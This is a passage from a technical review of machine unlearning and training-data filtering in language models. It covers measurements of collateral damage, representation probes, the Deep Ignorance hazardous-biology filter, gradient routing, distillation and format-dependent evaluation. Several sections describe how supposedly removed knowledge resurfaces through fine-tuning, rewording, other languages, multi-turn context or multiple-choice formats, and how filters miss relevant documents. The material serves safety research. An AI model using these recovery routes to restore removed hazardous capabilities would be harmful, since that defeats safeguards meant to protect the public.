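BiForget did best on every measure. The other three alternatives also beat the official documents on distance and variety, but they removed less knowledge. The filter-based set had more than twice the variety of the official one but removed very little. The official documents had some advantage because they share sources with the questions. Even so, good scores in an embedding space are not enough to show that a forget set will work.

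### Similarity and damage to neighbouring concepts

Embeddings may be more useful for choosing what to retain. In *SGPVT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a model that takes both images and text unlearn how to recognise Joe Biden, then tested it on seven other people and characters, from Hello Kitty to Nancy Pelosi. They measured how similar each was to Biden using the cosine similarity of embeddings from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared embedding space. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The values ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.7, and the model's accuracy fell smoothly as similarity rose.

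One target and seven comparisons are weak evidence for a general rule about gradients. The researchers' larger experiments give much better evidence that accuracy falls most on nearby concepts. They asked GPT-4 for people and things directly related to each target, such as family members and political opponents, and collected 100 images of each. They kept a related concept only if the original model recognised it in at least half of its images. The table gives some of the results for LLaVA-1.5 as percentage accuracy, with general accuracy measured on standard benchmarks.

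| Target and model size | Related concepts, before | Related, after gradient ascent | Related, after SGPVT | General, before and after gradient ascent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donald Trump, 7B | 93.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 58.2 / 57.2 |
| Donald Trump, 13B | 91.9 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 62.3 / 60.0 |
| Joe Biden, 7B | 98.5 | 68.5 | 75.5 | 58.2 / 55.9 |
| Joe Biden, 13B | 99.5 | 46.1 | 56.1 | 62.3 / 58.5 |
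| Harry Potter, 7B | 97.9 | 24.6 | 34.5 | 58.2 / 56.6 |

A general benchmark would miss most of this damage. When the smaller model unlearned Donald Trump, its general accuracy fell by one point, while its accuracy on related people fell by 74 points. The amount of damage is also hard to predict. The larger model lost much less than the smaller one when the target was Trump, but much more when it was Biden.

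These results suggest that a retain set should include close neighbours of the target, since those concepts are most at risk. General text like Wikitext gives them little protection, although CUT worked better with that kind of retain set. If damage rises smoothly with similarity to the target, developers have no natural cutoff for deciding which neighbours to include.

Li, Zhang and colleagues avoid collecting neighbours by making artificial ones. An image reaches the language model as a series of vectors called visual tokens. The method finds the tokens that matter most for recognising the target and rotates each one until it has a chosen similarity $s$ to the original:

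$$\tilde v=\hat v\cos\theta+\hat n\sin\theta,\qquad \theta=\arccos s$$

Here $\hat v$ is the original token scaled to length one, and $\hat n$ is a random direction perpendicular to it. During training, $s$ moves back and forth between nearly 1 and a lower limit equal to the target's average similarity to 100 unrelated images. The model learns to respond to the altered tokens as a frozen copy of the original model would, while gradient ascent removes the real target.

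SGPVT protected related concepts better than gradient ascent in every row of the table, but it usually prevented only a small part of the damage. For Biden on the smaller model, it prevented less than a quarter. One possible reason is that most random directions don't lead to a real neighbour, so the altered tokens may not represent any particular person. The length of training had a much bigger effect. In one test of SGPVT, accuracy on related concepts fell from 98.5% after five steps to 0.5% after thirty. The researchers haven't tested SGPVT on text-only models.

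*DISCERN* (2026) uses a similar substitute in image classification. It fits a distribution to the embeddings of each class to keep, then draws artificial embeddings from it to replace real images. These go straight into the final classifier, while images of the classes to forget pass through the whole network. The artificial embeddings can therefore guide the classifier directly, but not the earlier layers that produce embeddings. The method also needs a list of classes in advance, which a broad field of knowledge doesn't have.

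### Comparing unlearned models with retrained ones

Activations can also show whether unlearning changed a model in the right way. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with models that had never seen the forgotten images. Their main experiment targeted one of ten image classes. They retrained ten models from scratch without that class, using different random seeds, to see how much retrained models naturally differ from each other.

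A simple argument shows why outputs alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a classifier's last layer multiplies its internal vector $h$ by a matrix $W$, and that some nonzero vector $z_0$ satisfies $Wz_0=0$. Then

$$W(h+z_0)=Wh,$$

so two models can give identical outputs on every image while one has an extra component $z_0$ in its activations for forgotten images.

The researchers' first measure, centred kernel alignment, compares how two models arrange the same images. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' activations, $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$ are tables of how similar each pair of images is within each model. The measure is 1 when the tables match up to scale:

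$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|\,\|YY^{\top}\|}$$

The second measure compares the directions in which unlearning and retraining move the activations. For a set of images, the researchers calculate the shift in average activation from the original model to the unlearned one, and from the original model to each retrained one. They then take the cosine similarity of the two shifts. A value near 1 means that the directions are nearly the same.

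The table gives results for several unlearning methods. The similarity and direction columns show averages over the ten retrained models. A separate retrained model serves as a control. The last column shows how accurately a new linear classifier recognises the forgotten class after being trained on the frozen activations with the original labels.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | Internal similarity, forgotten images | Direction, forgotten images | Direction, retained images | Probe accuracy on forgotten class |
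| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | – | – | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.800 | 0.956 | 0.543 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 0.925 | −0.280 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 0.884 | −0.336 | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 0.767 | 0.278 | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 0.816 | 0.401 | 83.4% |

All four unlearning methods had perfect output scores, but none matched the retrained models internally. Most moved the representations of the forgotten images in roughly the right direction. For the retained images, SCRUB and SSD moved the average representation in a direction partly opposite to retraining. Yong and colleagues call this an asymmetry between forget and retain samples.

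Part of the asymmetry comes from the measure itself, because the retrained control also had a gap of 0.413 between the two directions. POUR-P's gap was almost the same, at 0.415, but SCRUB and SSD had gaps of about 1.2, which are too large to be explained by chance differences between training runs. SCRUB's average shift on retained images was also more than four times as large as the shift from retraining. A change in the average position can still leave most of the arrangement of images intact, and SSD's internal similarity on retained images was 0.897, close to the control's 0.926.

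The researchers also checked whether the mismatch was larger than normal variation. They resampled the ten retrained models 10,000 times and calculated a range for each measure. Across seven unlearning methods and six measures, every result fell outside the retrained range in at least 95% of the resamples, except for two inconclusive results for POUR-P. A result inside the range would not prove complete forgetting.

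Which method comes closest to retraining depends on the measure. POUR-P did best on internal similarity among these methods, yet a probe could recover the forgotten class from its activations 83% of the time. SCRUB did worse on similarity but almost matched retraining on the probe. Even for the retrained model, the probe recovered the class 45% of the time, while guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. A model can learn features from other images that help to distinguish a class it has never seen, so removal can succeed without the probe failing completely.

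An attack that trains the model on five forgotten images gives a more practical test. SSD recovered 90% accuracy on the forgotten class after 25 to 35 passes through those images, while the retrained models that recovered took 44 to 48 passes. However, Amnesiac never recovered, although it had the lowest internal similarity in the table and a probe accuracy of 75%. A large internal mismatch therefore isn't a reliable sign that the knowledge is easy to restore.

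Retraining the ten models took about one hour on a single A100 GPU. Retraining a large language model from scratch many times would take far too much compute. Yong and colleagues note that doing this for a concept would also require first defining the concept as a particular training set or distribution.

### Probes and features depend on their data

Searching a model's activations has the same problem, because researchers need examples of a concept to find its representation. They use a proxy dataset to train a probe or find a feature, then use the result to judge or extend a proxy dataset. If the first dataset has a gap, the probe or feature may have it too.

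The *Qwen-Scope* toxicity experiment shows how this works. For each feature $f$, the researchers calculated how much more often it was active on toxic text than on clean text:

$$\Delta_f=P(f\text{ active}\mid\text{toxic})-P(f\text{ active}\mid\text{clean})$$

The classifier uses the features that differed most between 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples, and labels a text toxic if any of these features is active anywhere in it. On 1,000 other English examples from the same collection, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.90 at the best layer.

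The formula can select a feature that responds to any difference between the two groups, not only the intended concept. Suppose a developer looks for a virology feature by comparing virology papers with ordinary web pages. The top feature might respond to the style of scientific papers. It would still separate other virology papers from ordinary web pages, but it would miss virology in a forum post and respond to geology papers. Generating new text from this feature would add more papers on other subjects and leave out the forum posts.

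A test on different material can expose some of these mistakes. *Qwen-Scope* applied features found in English to twelve other languages without choosing new ones. The features worked well in many of them, especially in the larger of two models, so they weren't just responding to English words. But features found separately in each language overlapped more between European languages than between distant ones. An English dataset can therefore lead to features that are useful in other languages and still miss some that matter there.

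The WMDP probes were tested on questions from the same benchmark, which is an easier test. FAC Synthesis similarly depends on its anchor dataset. If no anchor text activates a feature, the method can't list that feature as missing. It also ignores any feature that GPT-4o mini wrongly judges irrelevant. The feature dictionary itself comes from a sample of text, so a rare subject may not have a clear feature of its own.

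Comparing two datasets by their features has the same limit. *Qwen-Scope* reports that 63% of the features active on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were also active on MATH, a set of competition problems. Only 10% of the features active on MATH were also active on GSM8K. Such a comparison can show what one dataset has and the other lacks, but it can't reveal what is missing from both.

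## Filtering training data when relevant documents are missed

A developer who trains a model from scratch can try to leave the unwanted documents out of the training data. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so a keyword list or a classifier has to find the relevant ones. In survey terms, the target population is every document that would teach the model the concept, and the frame is whatever the filter flags. If the filter fails to flag a relevant document, the model trains on it (undercoverage). If it flags a harmless one, the model loses something useful (overcoverage). Two standard measures describe these errors:

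$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{relevant documents flagged}}{\text{all relevant documents}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{relevant documents flagged}}{\text{all documents flagged}}$$

Missing relevant documents can do more harm in filtering than in unlearning. Unlearning with RMU had effects beyond the WMDP papers used in training, but a model learns as usual from every relevant document that a filter misses.

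### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

Several large developers mention filtering hazardous text, but *Deep Ignorance* notes that none of them explains exactly what they removed or how they checked the result. Its own filter, for biology that could help someone make a weapon, works as follows:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, reads 15,231 papers from the WMDP biology forget set and extracts scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in general text.
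2. The same model then looks at each term alone and drops those that have little to do with biological risk. The researchers also drop terms that are too common in general biology papers, which leaves 6,178.
3. The filter flags every document that contains two or more of these terms.
4. In the weaker version, a small classifier called ModernBERT reviews the flagged documents and removes only those that score above a threshold.

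The strong filter skips the last step and removes everything the list flags, which was 8.42% of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter uses the list alone in pretraining but adds the classifier in midtraining, where it removes 4.96%. The researchers set the classifier's threshold at only 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed only 2.02% of the midtraining documents.

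On test documents from the WMDP collections, including versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, the keyword list had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. When the researchers added web documents that Llama had labelled, recall was 98.2% and precision fell to 44.0%. These figures are for the keyword list, not the ModernBERT classifier.

The second recall figure is little evidence of the list's recall on the web, because the researchers took the added web documents from those the list had already flagged. The list couldn't miss any of them, and a relevant web page that uses none of the listed terms couldn't enter the test. The published counts support this, since recall rises from 98.0% to 98.2% if the list catches every added document.

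Llama judged only about 11% of the 75,000 flagged web documents to be relevant, which gives a better idea of the overcoverage. If that share held for everything the strong filter removed from the pretraining data, about 3.9 million of the 34.5 million removed documents were relevant. If the filter missed 2% of the relevant documents, about 80,000 would remain in the training data, more than three times the number of papers in the WMDP forget set. This rough calculation assumes that the list finds relevant web pages as reliably as it finds scientific papers.

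Even with the classifier, the filter mistakenly removed documents such as a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short and a question about protecting computer code from reverse engineering.

Other filters have similar problems. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed text about AI with a keyword list that also favoured recall over precision and flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a classifier marked harmful documents so that the researchers could add comments to them. An audit of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe confirmed that rating for only 2.7% and found that 61% were benign. The paper notes that the audit sampled only flagged documents, so it couldn't measure how many harmful documents the classifier had missed.

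### What the filtered models knew

*Deep Ignorance* compares models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens with and without filtering. The table gives accuracy on two versions of the WMDP biology test. The multiple-choice version has 868 questions and excludes those that other models could answer from the choices alone. In the other version, the model never sees the choices together, and its answer is the choice to which it gives the highest probability. Guessing gives 25% on both. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

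| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Multiple choice | Choices hidden | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List (strong filter) | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List (weak filter) | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

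When the answer choices were hidden, every filtered model scored close to guessing. On multiple choice, the filtered models stayed 9 to 12 points above guessing, so filtering removed only about a third to a half of the unfiltered model's advantage. With 868 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the results don't show which filter removed the most knowledge. General ability barely changed, and the weak filter raised it slightly, possibly because the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept a lot of science in the training data.

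Filtered models also regained the knowledge much more slowly than unlearned ones during later fine-tuning. This advantage lasted through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related text.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the forget set, then tested models with and without the relevant abstract. Filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of the target subject, made it harder for them to use the abstract. The researchers suggest that a company could take advantage of this weakness in filtering by giving trusted users a filtered model connected to a restricted database.

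### When the filter and the test share a source

The keyword list, most of the classifier's positive examples and the test questions all derive from WMDP. A low score therefore shows that the filter removed many of the documents that would have taught the model the answers. It is weaker evidence that the filter removed documents on hazardous topics WMDP leaves out, because the keyword list may lack their vocabulary and the test has no questions on them.

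*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges part of this problem. It says that its labelled examples are almost all scientific papers and that a classifier trained on them may do badly on other kinds of text, so the researchers added the rewritten papers and the web documents. They did not measure the filter's accuracy on the actual training data because, they say, labelling enough of it would be too hard. Instead, they argue that a WMDP score near chance suggests "sufficiently high recall".

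That argument holds for the kind of knowledge WMDP tests. It extends to hazardous biology as a whole only if the filter caught the untested topics equally well, which the experiment did not measure. The low precision is some reason for optimism, because a list that removes so much ordinary biology and medicine probably also removes hazardous material its makers never thought of. Rewriting the papers helps with differences in style but can't add a subject that none of them discuss.

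Evidence from models trained on biological sequences instead of text is mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data. This increased a 650-million-parameter model's loss on viral proteins by an amount that grew throughout training, while the increase on other proteins stayed below 0.006. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo2-7B, whose developers had also filtered its training data, and concluded that it had probably learned hazardous knowledge anyway. A linear probe on its activations did 77% better at a relevant prediction task than one on Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model. That comparison can't establish whether the model learned this knowledge from data the filter missed or inferred it from permitted data.

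### Relevant passages inside ordinary documents

A filter that keeps or removes whole documents cannot remove a relevant paragraph without also removing the harmless page around it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents. Their filter removes individual tokens instead. They tested it on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

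At the same loss on medical text, models trained with the token filter had a lower loss on biology than models trained with a document filter. To predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, an unfiltered model would have needed one seven-thousandth of the training compute, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can still work well if the developer lowers its threshold and trains the model with enough compute. Lowering the threshold reduces undercoverage but increases overcoverage.

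It is unclear whether missed documents matter more in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. But in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. They infer that larger models need more accurate filters. The two findings may be compatible, because malicious documents are designed to have an effect, whereas a model may learn very little from a page the filter missed.

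The removed documents can also be used to suppress what the model learns from the documents that remain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used a medical filter that removed 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the removed documents with the highest medical scores. At about one billion parameters, loss on answers to medical questions was 4.09 higher than an unfiltered model's, compared with 1.27 higher for filtering alone. Loss on biology answers rose by 0.59 with gradient ascent and 0.44 with filtering alone. The model trained with gradient ascent also needed about 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as the model that was only filtered to match the unfiltered model on medical papers, though that was still only about 2 million tokens.

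The damage extended to medical text outside the suppression set, so this method might reduce the effect of documents that a filter misses. But Glarou and Jaggi didn't measure this separately. They note that even a sophisticated filter only estimates what the model will learn from the remaining data.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer trains the model on the documents labelled as unwanted instead of removing them, but directs what it learns from them into a small set of reserved weights and deletes those weights after training. Cloud and colleagues proposed that the reserved weights would also absorb much of what the model learns from relevant documents that nobody had labelled.

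Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. Let $\theta_f$ be the reserved weights and $\theta_r$ the rest, with gradients $g_f$ and $g_r$. In simplified form, a training step with step size $\eta$ changes the weights as follows:

$$\text{labelled target text:}\quad (\theta_f,\theta_r)\rightarrow(\theta_f-\eta g_f,\ \theta_r)$$

$$\text{unlabelled text:}\quad (\theta_f,\theta_r)\rightarrow(\theta_f-\eta g_f,\ \theta_r-\eta g_r)$$

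Labelled target text changes only the reserved weights, $\theta_f$, while unlabelled text changes all the weights. For clearly harmless text, the method sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its predictions, so training adjusts the other weights to work without them. After training, the developer sets $\theta_f$ to zero permanently.

Once labelled examples have trained the reserved weights ($\theta_f$) on the target subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. This happens even though the method does not protect the remaining weights ($\theta_r$) from unlabelled text, so they could in principle learn just as much from it. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring gradient sizes with all masking turned off. Relative to the size of the weights, target text produced much larger updates to the reserved weights than to the rest.

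The original version of gradient routing blocks the training signal as it passes backwards through the model's activations. This also changes the gradients for earlier layers and lets target text alter some weights that the developer will keep. Selective Gradient Masking computes all the gradients normally and then discards the ones for $\theta_r$. In both experiments below, it gave a better trade-off between removing the target and keeping everything else than the original version did.

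#### Spanish stories with missing labels

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In each layer, they reserved the weights of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units. Because they knew the language of every story, they could choose what share of the Spanish stories to leave unlabelled.

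With 1% unlabelled, the model ended up almost as bad at Spanish as one trained with a perfect filter. At any given English loss, its Spanish loss was higher than that of a model trained with a filter that missed 1%. Its English was somewhat worse, with a final loss about equal to what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

To compare higher rates, the researchers asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to read to do equally well:

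$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens}}$$

With 20% of the Spanish data unlabelled, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but did only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish data was unlabelled. By this definition, a filter's leakage is always 100%, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, which suggests that the method may work better in larger models. In a wider test that also labelled some English stories as Spanish, filtering removed knowledge of Spanish as effectively as the method did only when the filter missed nothing.

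The bilingual experiment is strong evidence about one kind of error, missing documents that resemble the labelled ones. The unlabelled stories were similar to the labelled stories and in the same language, so the reserved weights could easily absorb them. A real filter is more likely to miss documents that differ from its examples, such as a whole topic with its own vocabulary. The experiment doesn't test that case, and those documents might activate the reserved weights much less.

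#### Biology in Wikipedia

The second experiment used labels with natural errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and targeted the articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labels as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Articles with other labels, especially those on medicine, also contain an unknown amount of biology, so this experiment has no exact rate of missed text.

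They compared the method with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and Earth and environment. The table shows each model's loss converted into compute. A figure of 95% means that an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 95% less training. The figure should be high for biology and low elsewhere.

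| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The difference between 95% and 99% is fivefold in training, because an unfiltered model needs 5% of its training to match the weakly filtered model's knowledge of biology but only 1% to match the masked model's. Selective Gradient Masking also damaged knowledge of related subjects much less than the strict filter did, but much more than the weak one. The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge because they used the saved training time on other articles. The masked model's compute penalty on general knowledge was about 5%, though the paper gives 6% elsewhere.

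The researchers repeated the experiment with military articles as the target and saw similar trends. In later fine-tuning on biology, the masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million biology tokens to reach the unfiltered model's loss. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the model treated with RMU needed 13 million.

All of these results come from small models and measure how well those models predict text. The models were too weak for a test like WMDP, so nobody yet knows whether the method would remove a dangerous ability from a large model. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a masked model, like a filtered one, could still use information in its prompt.

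*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. When a detector flags unintended behaviour in an attempt, training updates only the removable weights on that attempt and doubles their update to make up for the blocked update to the other weights.

### Unlearning followed by distillation

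Labelling the training data is expensive, and Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, claim to need labels for only 0.01% of it. They first apply an ordinary unlearning algorithm to a finished model, using a small labelled forget set and retain set. They then train a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one on unlabelled pretraining text. This second step is called distillation. For each piece of text $x$, the new model's predictions $p_{\text{new}}$ should match the unlearned model's predictions $p_{\text{un}}$:

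$$\min\ \mathbb{E}_x\sum_t p_{\text{un}}(t\mid x)\log\frac{p_{\text{un}}(t\mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(t\mid x)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $t$. An unlearned model often still holds the knowledge in its weights without showing it in its output. The new model learns only from that output, so it mostly picks up the wanted abilities and not the hidden knowledge. In some experiments, it relearned the target almost as slowly as a model trained with perfect filtering.

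The 0.01% figure comes from a 100-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the target. At that rate, the labelled text is at most about 200,000 tokens. Korean is unusually easy to specify because it has its own script, and a few pages are enough to distinguish it from English. Hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology, so a tiny sample is less likely to represent it.

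Distillation also can't make up for topics missing from the forget set. If unlearning misses a topic, the unlearned model's predictions still contain information about it, and the new model can learn it from them. Lee and colleagues didn't test forget sets with missing topics, but they found that the result can depend on how well the initial unlearning works. In an experiment on removing multiplication and division, RMU was worse than another algorithm at removing the unwanted skills while keeping the wanted ones, and the model distilled after RMU was also less resistant to relearning.

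Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of compute. A cheaper variant, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of random weights:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{un}}+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. Damaging the model more makes the removal last longer but requires more training to restore the wanted abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60 to 80% of the compute needed for retraining.

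The results on WMDP were weaker. With Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the return of the removed knowledge, but accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 4.88 points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the new model too little. Its training used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original pretraining, compared with 20 to 35% in the language and arithmetic experiments.

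## Testing removal on data unlike the forget set

The easiest way to test the result of filtering, unlearning or distillation is to reuse the forget set. That may be enough if the target is an exact string, such as a password. But it is weak evidence that a concept is gone, because an algorithm can do well on the forget set just by making those texts improbable. For example, a model may become unlikely to complete "Stephen King was born in" with "1947" and still pick 1947 from a list of four years.

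Machine learning researchers usually judge a model on held-out data, meaning examples it did not train on. When those examples also differ in kind from the training examples, they call the difference dataset shift. In survey terms, a test that reuses the forget set has a sampling frame that contains only questions the removal algorithm has already worked on, so its coverage bias can be large.

### Five ways to change the question

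Published tests vary five things. The table shows how each could apply to a model that should forget that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

| What changes | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Wording | The same question, rephrased or in another language |
| Task format | A sentence with a blank, or a list of times to choose from |
| Image | A photograph of the shuttle instead of its name |
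| Context | A question late in a conversation, or one that takes two steps to work out |
| Nearness to the topic | The year of Challenger's first flight, which the model should still know |

The evidence is mixed on whether unlearning carries over to reworded questions. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), unlearned models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on differently worded questions about the same claims. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports almost no such gap for forgotten facts, with scores differing by −3.7 to +1.6 percentage points between the original questions and unseen rewordings. The gaps were larger, up to 20.7 points, for knowledge that the models should have kept.

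A change of language makes more difference. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B after it had learned a set of facts in English, Chinese and Russian. Unlearning in English lowered the score for correct answers by 93 points in English (from 97), but by only 9 in Chinese and 4 in Russian. The script can also matter. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned facts in English passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script.

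*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that, with many methods, removed answers also came back once a conversation included a correction or earlier related turns, although it tested only two models and only multiple-choice questions. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, removed facts leaked through questions that required several steps of reasoning, sometimes more easily than through direct questions.

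Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compare the forget set with related material and with general text. Unlearning the WMDP documents with RMU shifted a measure of how sensitive Llama-3.1-8B's weights were to a text by 7.05% for the forget set, 6.04% for related material and 0.24% for Wikipedia. A comparison with Wikipedia alone would make the change look confined to the forget set.

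### The same fact in another format

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, studied task format in the most detail. They call the problem form-dependent bias and built a benchmark, ORT, to measure it. ORT extends Jin and colleagues' benchmark of 200 famous people, and has 12,294 questions about the people to forget and 22,758 about knowledge to keep.

The questions come in four formats: a plain question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a question whose answer the model must spell out character by character. The multiple-choice questions cover the same facts as the sentences with blanks, and the spelling questions the same facts as the plain ones, so comparing results within each pair isolates the effect of format.

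The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as a percentage of its original value. The figures are averages over the first 100 people, with a separate unlearning run for each person. ROCR is the researchers' own method.

| Method | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelling | Plain question, facts to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
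| Gradient ascent | 42.5% | 49.0% | 20.0% | 14.6% | 8.4% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 46.8% | 53.4% | 19.6% | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Refusal training | 58.1% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 19.2% | 48.1% |
| Preference training with refusals | 48.9% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 33.0% |
| ROCR | 71.5% | 59.6% | 24.5% | 28.7% | 3.5% |

The two refusal methods trained on questions and answers, and their effect shrank as the test looked less like a plain question. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation trained on ordinary passages, so they did about equally well on plain questions and fill-in-the-blank questions. They did worse when the answer was made of different tokens from those in the passages. Training had lowered the probability of the token "1947", but not of the letter "A" that stands for 1947 in a list of options, or of the separate digits.

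Guessing accounts for some of the difference. If the multiple-choice questions have four options, a model with none of the tested knowledge would still give the right letter a probability of about 25%. The probability could therefore fall only from 71.5% to about 25%, a relative drop of 65%. Gradient ascent produced about three tenths of that maximum drop, and refusal training less than a tenth. The bias remains after this correction, but it is smaller than in the raw percentages.

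Question format also affects tests for side effects. Refusal training cut the probability of correct answers about knowledge the model was meant to keep by 48.1% on plain questions and by only 5.3% on multiple choice. A developer who checked for damage with MMLU, which is multiple choice, would have seen little change.

On a second model, Mistral-7B, negative preference optimisation mostly caused general damage. The 79.5% fall that made it appear to solve the spelling problem came with a 71.6% fall on facts the model was meant to keep.

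### Redirecting a name

Ye and colleagues argue that people can ask about a concept in endless ways, so an algorithm should act on something all of those ways share, the model's internal representation of the concept. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), makes a model treat one name as another. In the main experiments, the replacement was Donald Trump. To redirect Stephen King, the method works as follows:

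1. The model reads five sentences containing King's name. At the name's last token, the method records the activations that enter a weight matrix $W$ in an early layer, and averages them to get $k_f$.
2. The method also averages the model's internal state at each of the two names, giving $h_f$ for King and $h_t$ for Trump. If $v_f$ is the layer's current output for King, the new output should be $v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f)$.
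3. The method replaces $W$ with a new matrix $\hat W$ that produces this output for King and leaves other outputs as they were:

$$\hat W k_f \approx v_r,\qquad \hat W K_0 \approx W K_0$$

The columns of $K_0$ are activations for other text, which the researchers estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. They need to do this only once per model. Each redirection then takes about 21 seconds, because $\hat W$ has a direct formula and the model needs no further training.

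On Llama, ROCR beat the other methods in all four formats and lowered the probability of answers about knowledge to keep by no more than 7.8% in each. But its effect still depended on the format. The probability of answers about knowledge to remove fell by 71.5% on plain questions and by 24.5% on multiple choice, where ROCR did only slightly better than gradient ascent. On Mistral, the multiple-choice fall was 18.7%.

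The method also depends on a name. All the targets were people, and the example prompts that try to get around the removal still mention King. A question about "the author of *Carrie*" might not produce the activations that trigger the redirection, and a subject like hazardous virology has no single name to redirect. The redirected model also produces false statements, such as that King's first novel was *The Art of the Deal*. Someone who wanted their details removed might object to having them replaced with another person's.

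### Broader questions and broader training

Forgetting and retention need different kinds of test. The facts to forget may be few, but the model should fail on them however someone asks, and it should retain everything else it knows. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called SUITE around this difference in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. It has four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

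Each topic has 25 facts to forget, and each fact has three kinds of question. For example, a direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart, and a reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Indirect questions, which appear only in the test, refer to the topic without naming it, as in "the disaster of January 1986".

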